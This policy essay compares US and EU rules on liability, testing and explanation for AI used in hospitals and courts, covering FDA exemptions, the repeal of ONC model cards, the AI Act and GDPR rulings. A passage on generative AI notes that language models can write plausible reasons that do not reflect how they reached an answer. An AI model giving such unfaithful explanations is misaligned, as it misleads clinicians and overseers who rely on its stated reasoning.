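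The missed bleed was the same in both versions. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, but the experiment did not test whether a second reading catches more bleeds. A second reading would also take up some of the time AI is meant to save.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Giving standard care on the AI's advice protected the doctor, but giving it after rejecting the AI's advice to do something unusual brought no similar protection.

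These participants decided alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. Many countries also have no juries in such cases. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out that court-appointed experts decide liability in some legal systems and may not think as US jurors do.

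### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person barely controlled it. A car's crumple zone collapses to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a panel light had misled them about whether a valve was shut.

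Doctors are in a similar position if a hospital gives them an opaque tool, little time and formal responsibility for every decision. One of the ten doctors interviewed said of prescribing, "It's still 100% on me". *Explainability matters* notes that developers are less liable when a human user remains in control. They therefore have a reason to call a product advisory even if its users have only seconds to consider the advice.

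An experiment with 199 mock jurors gives Elish some support and suggests that the victim may also take the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When told that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they often shifted that blame to the user and the victim.

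This can cost the victim money, because many US courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Suppose the damages are $1,000,000 and a juror assigns 10% of the fault to the victim and 30% to the AI. If 12 of those 30 points move to the victim, the award falls from $900,000 to $780,000. However, the finding comes from only about 66 people, and not every juror shifted blame this way.

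Doctors already answer for tests they cannot fully explain. Few could describe how a laboratory analyser measures lactate, yet nobody thinks it unfair to expect them to use the result sensibly. But the doctor normally answers only for how they used the test, and the laboratory for running it properly. The doctor also knows roughly how often the test is wrong and can order another. Holding the doctor responsible seems fair when an AI tool comes with the same information and the same chance to check, but Elish's criticism still applies when it doesn't.

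### The dispute over who should carry the risk

*Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

In October 2026, US provider groups asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups were responding to an FDA discussion paper that drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). The Medical Group Management Association had already told the US health department that policy should not shift liability onto practices for technology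 developed elsewhere (AuntMinnie, *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption*).

Healthcare Dive reports that when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules.

The provider groups have a strong case on training data, updates and published error rates, which only the developer controls. Their case is weaker on local choices and conditions. Hospitals choose the alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model, and the developer of the eye-disease model that failed in Thailand did not control the lighting in the clinics. A hospital that bore none of the risk would also have less reason to test a tool before relying on it.

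The developer may not understand the model either, because many medical products now use a large language model from another company. One idea in the FDA's paper is to let the supplier of such a model file information about it with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the company selling the medical device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective. That company could then be answerable for a model it cannot inspect.

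Even sweeping changes to FDA rules would not end malpractice suits, because the agency regulates devices, while state law mostly decides who compensates patients. But if the FDA required companies to report errors, patients might find it easier to prove their claims.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union tried to address the problem of proof directly in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries its defective products cause, even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

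Under the directive, the woman with the missed bleed would still have to prove a defect, her injury and the causal link between them. But if she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective.

The claimant might receive the files and still be unable to explain the error. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, and she showed that a defect or causal link was likely, the court would have to presume that it existed, though the developer could rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants need not explain how the AI's characteristics make their case harder to prove.

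How much this helps will probably depend on the country. Where judges normally demand near certainty, "likely" is a much easier standard to meet. It may change little in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on what is more likely than not. The developer might still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

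The directive also keeps manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control, although they normally aren't liable for defects that arise after they sell a product. The stroke patient could use this rule against the provider, but would still have to show that the updated tool was less safe than people could expect. The tool's better average accuracy would weaken that claim.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. So no court has applied the new presumptions yet, and for some years many patients will encounter older products that the old rules still cover.

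The EU's Product Liability Directive leaves out most claims against doctors and hospitals, because they use the product but don't make it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for failing to test its AI therefore depends on national law.

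### Judges cannot be sued for their rulings

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not the loss of liberty itself, so it would do little for someone wrongly jailed because of a risk score. US product liability law has not covered these scores either. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man sued the foundation that developed the Public Safety Assessment after a court had released the suspect. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a product under New Jersey law.

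Suing the judge is even less promising, because judges are usually protected from lawsuits. T. Matthew Phillips, a party to a Nevada divorce case, accused Judge Mari Parlade of leaving a ruling entirely to AI. She had denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required. Phillips said his motions did contain the required words, though not in capital letters, and that a human reader would have noticed them. Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts his argument that a judge who delegates the whole decision has not performed a judicial act and so loses this protection.

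In August 2026, a federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a suit against a judge accused of relying on AI to make a ruling. Judicial immunity protects judges even when they act wrongly or maliciously, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned a case before the judge, so immunity applied even if she had relied "wholly" on AI. The court did not decide whether she had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the accusation.

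Judges have immunity so that they can decide cases without fear of being sued by the losing side, and that reason still applies when a judge uses software. But immunity also means that a person harmed by a judge's careless use of AI cannot get compensation from the judge, while a patient can at least try to get it from a doctor.

The remaining remedy is an appeal or a writ (an order from a higher court). A higher court could easily check Phillips's motions for the heading. A ruling would be harder to correct if an AI summary had led the judge to disbelieve an honest witness, since appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge on whom to believe.

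## What do the rules require, and what do they leave uncovered?

Appeals and lawsuits deal with a faulty system after it has harmed someone. Regulators can act earlier by making developers test a system and tell its users how well it works. US device law does this for some medical software, but it exempts software whose reasons a doctor can review. A second US rule requires developers to describe their predictive tools to hospitals until 28 December 2026, when the rule ends. The European Union's AI Act covers both hospitals and courts, but its main duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Neither US nor EU law gives patients a general right to learn why a diagnostic tool produced its output.

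### The FDA's four conditions

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of device law. The agency restated how it applies this exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January. Under the statute, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

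1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

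An X-ray classifier fails the first condition, no matter how well it explains its results, and an app that advises patients directly fails the third. A sepsis score calculated from the health record may well meet the first three, in which case its status depends on the fourth.

The fourth condition works well for simple tools. If a program recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are weak, and cites the guideline, the doctor can check both the guideline and the kidney test, so the doctor does not need a regulator to have checked the program first. But when a model has found its own pattern in hundreds of variables, the doctor has no guideline to look up.

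The previous guidance, from 2022, listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alert as an example of a device. Staff who have to act within minutes can hardly review the basis of an alert. Under that version, exempt software was also supposed to offer options instead of one specific answer, because the FDA worried about automation bias. Under the more lenient 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change may not reduce safety much, since the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong advice most often when they saw a list.

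In practice, the FDA has authorised some products while similar ones have been used without authorisation. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation.

### An exemption that depends on explanation

The fourth condition gives developers an incentive to explain their products. If they conclude that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, they can sell the software without asking the FDA, and no regulator checks whether the explanation is faithful. A company could add a SHAP chart to a boosted-tree model and argue that doctors can see why each score is high. The FDA might reject that argument, but only if it learned about the product.

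The condition also concerns whether doctors can review a recommendation, not whether it is any good. Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly at Michigan, although customers could read its formula. A readable but inaccurate model may therefore avoid device review, while an accurate black box has to go through it. The experiments with explanations give little reason to expect that doctors will make up for this by rejecting bad recommendations.

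One way to repair the exemption would be to add a fifth condition requiring the developer to publish external validation results. Doctors could then review both the reasons for a single recommendation and the evidence that the tool works. The 2022 guidance already recommended that developers summarise their validation results for users, but it is not binding.

Generative AI makes the fourth condition harder to apply. A language model can write reasons for any answer, so it always seems to offer something to review, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. If the FDA accepted such text as the basis of a recommendation, almost any assistant that gives doctors written advice could claim the exemption. The agency could require evidence that doctors can check, such as passages from the patient's record and a guideline. Doctors would still miss some errors, because the dermatologists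 in Chanda's study often accepted wrong answers when they thought a citation supported them.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It accepts that these devices may carry risks that other AI devices do not. The paper imposes no duties, and commenters disagreed about who should do the monitoring.

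### The 31 source attributes

Hospitals had another source of information about predictive tools, whether or not the FDA had reviewed them. The government's health-technology office, ONC, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but according to an ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all nonfederal acute-care hospitals in the US and about three-quarters of doctors' offices use certified products.

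In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required certified software to show 31 facts about each predictive tool that the developer supplied with it. ONC called these facts source attributes, and together they became known as the AI model card. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools. The cards began to appear in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the end of the rule, lists the main subjects the cards covered. Several of these subjects correspond to faults that researchers had found in earlier tools.

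| What the card described | A fault it might have revealed |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | A sponsor with an interest in the result |
| What the tool is for and what its output means | A score for health needs that really predicts costs |
| The data it uses and learned from | A sepsis warning that uses antibiotic orders as an input |
| How the developer validated it and how well it performs | Good results from the developer's own tests only |
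| How the developer will maintain and monitor it | Test results that are several years old |

A card described the tool in general, so a nurse could not learn from it why a particular patient had set off an alert. The software had to show the card to selected users at the hospital, but did not have to show it to patients or outside researchers. A developer with no external validation results could comply by marking those fields as unavailable. Still, an empty field would have given a hospital's AI committee a good reason to test the tool itself before switching it on.

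### Why the government removed the cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the source attributes. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2025), gives a political reason and several practical ones. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on safe and trustworthy AI and told agencies to review their actions under it. ONC conceded that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before that order, but said that the attributes and the order had similar aims. California replied that an executive order alone cannot justify repealing a regulation, citing court rulings.

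The main practical reason was that nobody seemed to read the cards. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to read them. ONC also said it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the cards had led any hospital to remove a bad algorithm or to test an algorithm on its own patients.

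This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the cards had existed for less than a year and hospitals had no duty to report who opened them. The developers who said that clinicians ignored the cards also had to produce them. They may well have been right, since a nurse on a night shift is unlikely to read about training data. But according to Nonalgorithmic, some public commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the teams that buy software and oversee its safety. A hospital needs to read a card when it chooses a tool and again after an update, so low readership would not show that the cards are useless.

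In 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how healthcare providers deal with racial bias in commercial algorithms. Many of the hospitals that responded said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased. They generally could not see how the vendor had built its model. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether bias remained, which is the mistake Obermeyer and colleagues had exposed three years earlier.

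That shows a need for information, but not that the cards met it. California also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents considered transparency about AI important. People who join such a group are likely to say so, and they may value transparency without reading the cards. The coalition has since introduced its own model card at 36 health systems, which is better evidence because these organisations put some work into it without being required to by a federal rule.

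ONC also complained that the rule treated similar products differently. Developers of certified record software had to produce cards, while other companies that sold medical AI did not, and ONC had no authority over them. This difference is unfair, and it could push hospitals towards less transparent products if the cards made certified tools more expensive. California calls the repeal a "lowest common denominator" approach and argues that a standard for certified software influences the whole market, since nearly every hospital uses some. Instead of repealing the rule, Congress could remove the unfairness by extending the requirement to all companies that sell medical AI.

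ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, and California's letter, taken together. So ONC gave way to its critics on many points, but it still repealed the requirement for the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the cards had opposed the repeal, and TechTarget lists the American Hospital Association among the opponents. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software developers and had asked for the change, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

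The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The repeal of the source attributes takes effect in December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that developers will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools, including by watching for drift.

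### Do disclosure rules cost more than they help?

The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of about $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%:

$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The figure covers all 21 criteria that ONC removed or revised. Many of them have nothing to do with AI, so the cards account for only part of the figure.

When ONC introduced the cards, it expected hospitals to use them to compare tools and choose more accurate ones. It calculated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, or about $300 million a year. If the cards had achieved 36% of that, they would have been worth as much as all the savings from HTI-5. The case for repeal therefore depends on ONC's claim that the benefits did not appear, and ONC's only support for this is that it found no research showing them.

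Epic's sepsis model gives some support to ONC's doubts. Many healthcare organisations were still using the first version seven months after the cards arrived. If the Michigan study had not persuaded them to switch, a card was unlikely to. ONC's $3 billion estimate assumed that hospitals act on what they read, so it was probably far too optimistic.

But if the cards are removed, hospitals that want the information will still have to work to get it. To illustrate with invented hours, suppose a developer spends 400 hours a year on the card for its sepsis model. If each of the 731 hospitals that used Epic's second version instead spent five hours getting the same facts from the vendor, they would spend 3,655 hours in total. A fact that hundreds of customers need usually takes less time overall if the developer writes it down once. The government counted developers' savings, but California objects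 that the proposal ignored the losses to hospitals.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. Independent hospitals have less bargaining power and already test their models much less often than hospitals in groups, so the repeal is likely to do the most harm there.

A better reform would have dropped the bedside display but kept the duty to give customers the information. That would have addressed ONC's objection about busy clinicians and saved developers the cost of building screens that nobody opens. ONC could also have replaced some descriptions of the training data with results from hospitals that use the tool.

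A Medicare pilot programme called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows how much such results can reveal. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, along with press coverage of them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% had approval after human review. For every 100 requests:

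not approved by the AI = 100 − 62 = 38

approved later by people = 84 − 62 = 22

share reversed = 22 / 38 ≈ 58%

Some of these reversals may be harmless if the system was designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. But a patient whose request the AI did not approve would want to know that people eventually approved most such requests. Counting reversals is easy and doesn't require understanding the model.

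### What is left for US patients

According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule leaves the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to a federal rule against discrimination. Neither fills the gap. The FDA does not review software that meets its four conditions, so ONC is relying on an agency without power over many of these tools. Congress also excluded administrative software from device law. California's letter describes a model that predicted which patients at the University of California San Francisco would miss appointments, so that clinics could book two people into the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. Double-booking can delay care, but the FDA does not examine this kind of software.

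The discrimination rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics. California points out that this will be much harder without the cards. Even with the cards, providers following the rule would miss some biased tools. The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race as an input, so a hospital looking for tools that did would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to discover the bias before the ban could be enforced.

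### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

A single EU law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both medical and judicial AI. It bans some uses of AI and puts detailed duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a result, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly.

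A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, its use may be listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that helps judicial authorities to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, and tools that law-enforcement bodies use to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Second, the system may be a product, or a safety part of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I. Most diagnostic software is in this second group because EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment at least in class IIa. Devices in that class need approval from an independent assessor called a notified body.

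A developer can argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for instance because it only translates documents or performs another narrow task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as those that score a person's risk of reoffending.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal record, but its questionnaire also covers friends who take drugs. It would probably count as high-risk rather than banned, though a version without the criminal record might be illegal.

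The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A court could therefore use a secret points table written by people without any of these duties applying, even though the defendant would find it as opaque as a neural network.

### Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital or court using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the human oversight it needs and, where relevant, how well it works for particular groups of people.

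This resembles the American model card, but it applies more widely and carries legal penalties. It doesn't require an interpretable model. The instructions must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable", so a developer with a black box can comply by reporting how accurate the model is and where it fails. That is a sensible choice for medicine, because post-hoc explanations so often mislead. It helps a court less, because the error rates in the instructions don't give a judge reasons for detaining a particular person.

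Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and ignore or reverse an output. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not achieve much, since planted errors still misled the trained doctors in Pakistan. A hospital would do better to measure how often its staff overrule the system and how often they are right to do so. The Act requires developers to monitor their systems once they are in use, but it does not require these figures.

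The Act is stricter about who checks medical devices than about who checks court software. A notified body examines a medical device before it goes on sale. For a risk score used by a court, the developer assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. The court must then assess the effect on fundamental rights itself, but it has to rely largely on what the developer tells it. This seems backwards, because courts find it harder than hospitals to test a system themselves.

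### The delay, and the position of medical devices

The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed both because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as judicial AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
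| Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the new date can remain largely outside the rules until their developers significantly change the design, so a private hospital could keep using an older, unchanged model for years. For public authorities' systems, the 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030.

Even with the later date, it is not settled which duties will apply to medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, where the 2024 text placed medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply only once the EU writes them into the law for that product. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two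 overlapping laws.

If lawmakers accept that proposal, Articles 13 and 14 will not bind device makers directly. Patients would keep some protection, because device law already requires clinical evidence, a notified body's approval and monitoring after sale. But device law is less explicit than the AI Act about automation bias and performance in different groups. How much protection patients lost would depend on how many of the AI Act's requirements the Commission later added to the device rules.

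### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

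The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to systems in Annex III, so it does not cover most patients. A tool that reads brain scans is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a patient whom it wrongly cleared has no such right. However, Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. If a hospital used a sepsis score to decide who sees a doctor first, a patient at the back of the queue could ask for an explanation. Patients would not have this right if the score only warned a nurse on a ward.

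The distinction makes some sense, since reasons matter most to patients when a score is used to ration care. But it depends on how the developer describes the product's purpose, and a missed warning on a ward can be just as deadly as a denial of care.

A defendant would have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, subject to exceptions in EU or national law, but it is not clear how much the explanation would have to include. A court could say that it ordered detention for three reasons: a high risk score, missed hearings and a previous escape. That describes the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but the defendant still wouldn't know why the score was high. Article 86 also doesn't clearly entitle anyone to learn how much a wrong entry raised their score, which is what Glenn Rodríguez needed to know.

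The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably can't be used yet. It depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the chapter that the EU postponed. Article 86 itself is outside that chapter, but a person who asked for an explanation before December 2027 would have to convince a court that the right already applies.

### A phone contract and a trade secret

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives some people a stronger right. The EU Court of Justice considered it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. She asked how the assessment had reached this result, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to give her enough information, partly because its method was a trade secret.

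The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The judges held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

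That is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the woman learned, for example, that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill on file, she could check whether the bill was hers. The word "actually" also seems to rule out an account that merely sounds plausible. A company that relied on an approximation such as LIME would have to show that the approximation matched the real calculation.

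The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy does not have to give the applicant everything, but it cannot simply refuse. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges also held that a country may not decide the result in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Wisconsin justices decided Eric Loomis's case without looking at the COMPAS formula, which a judge would have seen under the European approach.

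The ruling helps patients and defendants less than it helps customers. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a doctor normally decides what to do about a sepsis alert. In an earlier case, from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as the decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A patient might argue that a hospital's staff always follow the alert, but would need evidence of how they use it.

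The GDPR does not cover criminal courts when they process data to prosecute or punish crimes. A separate directive applies, and its right of access does not mention the logic involved in automated decisions. A person in jail therefore cannot rely on the provision that lets someone refused a €10 phone contract demand to know how an automated system assessed them. Defendants have other protections, including the right to a fair trial and national laws that require judges to give reasons, but these were not written to deal with automated scores.

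### A sepsis alert and a pretrial score under both systems

The United States has no general federal law on pretrial risk scores, so the rules depend on the state. Idaho's law, one of the strictest, has since 2019 opened the data and records behind pretrial tools to public inspection and testing, let defendants see how their own scores were calculated, and barred developers from using trade secrecy to prevent this. California requires agencies that run pretrial tools to validate them at least every three years and publish information about them. The table is based on the assumptions that the sepsis alert comes with a hospital's certified record software and that EU medical devices stay in Section A.

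| | Sepsis alert, US | Pretrial score, US | Sepsis alert, EU | Pretrial score, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told what | Selected hospital staff: the 31 attributes | Varies by state; in Idaho, the public can inspect the tool | The hospital: purpose, accuracy and risks | The court: purpose, accuracy and risks. The defendant: that the court uses the tool |
| Who must test it | The developer if the FDA treats it as a device; otherwise nobody | Varies by state; in California, the agency that uses it | The developer, with a notified body's review | The developer, without outside review |
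| Who can demand reasons | Nobody under a general federal rule | Defendants in Idaho; elsewhere it depends on the judge | Patients only if the tool sorts emergencies or in effect decides alone | The defendant, from the court |
| From when | Device rules apply now; the attributes end on 28 December 2026 | Idaho's law since 2019 | Device law applies now; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028, or 2 December 2027 for emergency sorting | 2 December 2027 |

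For the sepsis alert, European and American rules differ most on testing. A European hospital can expect that someone outside the company has examined the evidence, but an American hospital whose tool is exempt from device law has to examine it itself.

In the United States, whether the rules let a defendant examine a pretrial score depends mostly on the state. A defendant in Idaho can already check how a wrong entry changed the score, which is more than Article 86 clearly guarantees Europeans from 2027. In a state without such a law, a defendant has to persuade a judge to order disclosure, as Corey Pickett did with the DNA program in New Jersey. The proposed federal Rule 707 would not have helped, because it covered evidence at trial, not bail.

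The EU does better at telling defendants that a system exists, which they need to know before they can use any right to inspect it. From December 2027, courts must tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and developers must register most judicial systems in a public database. The database is less help with police tools, because the Act puts them in a part that the public cannot see.
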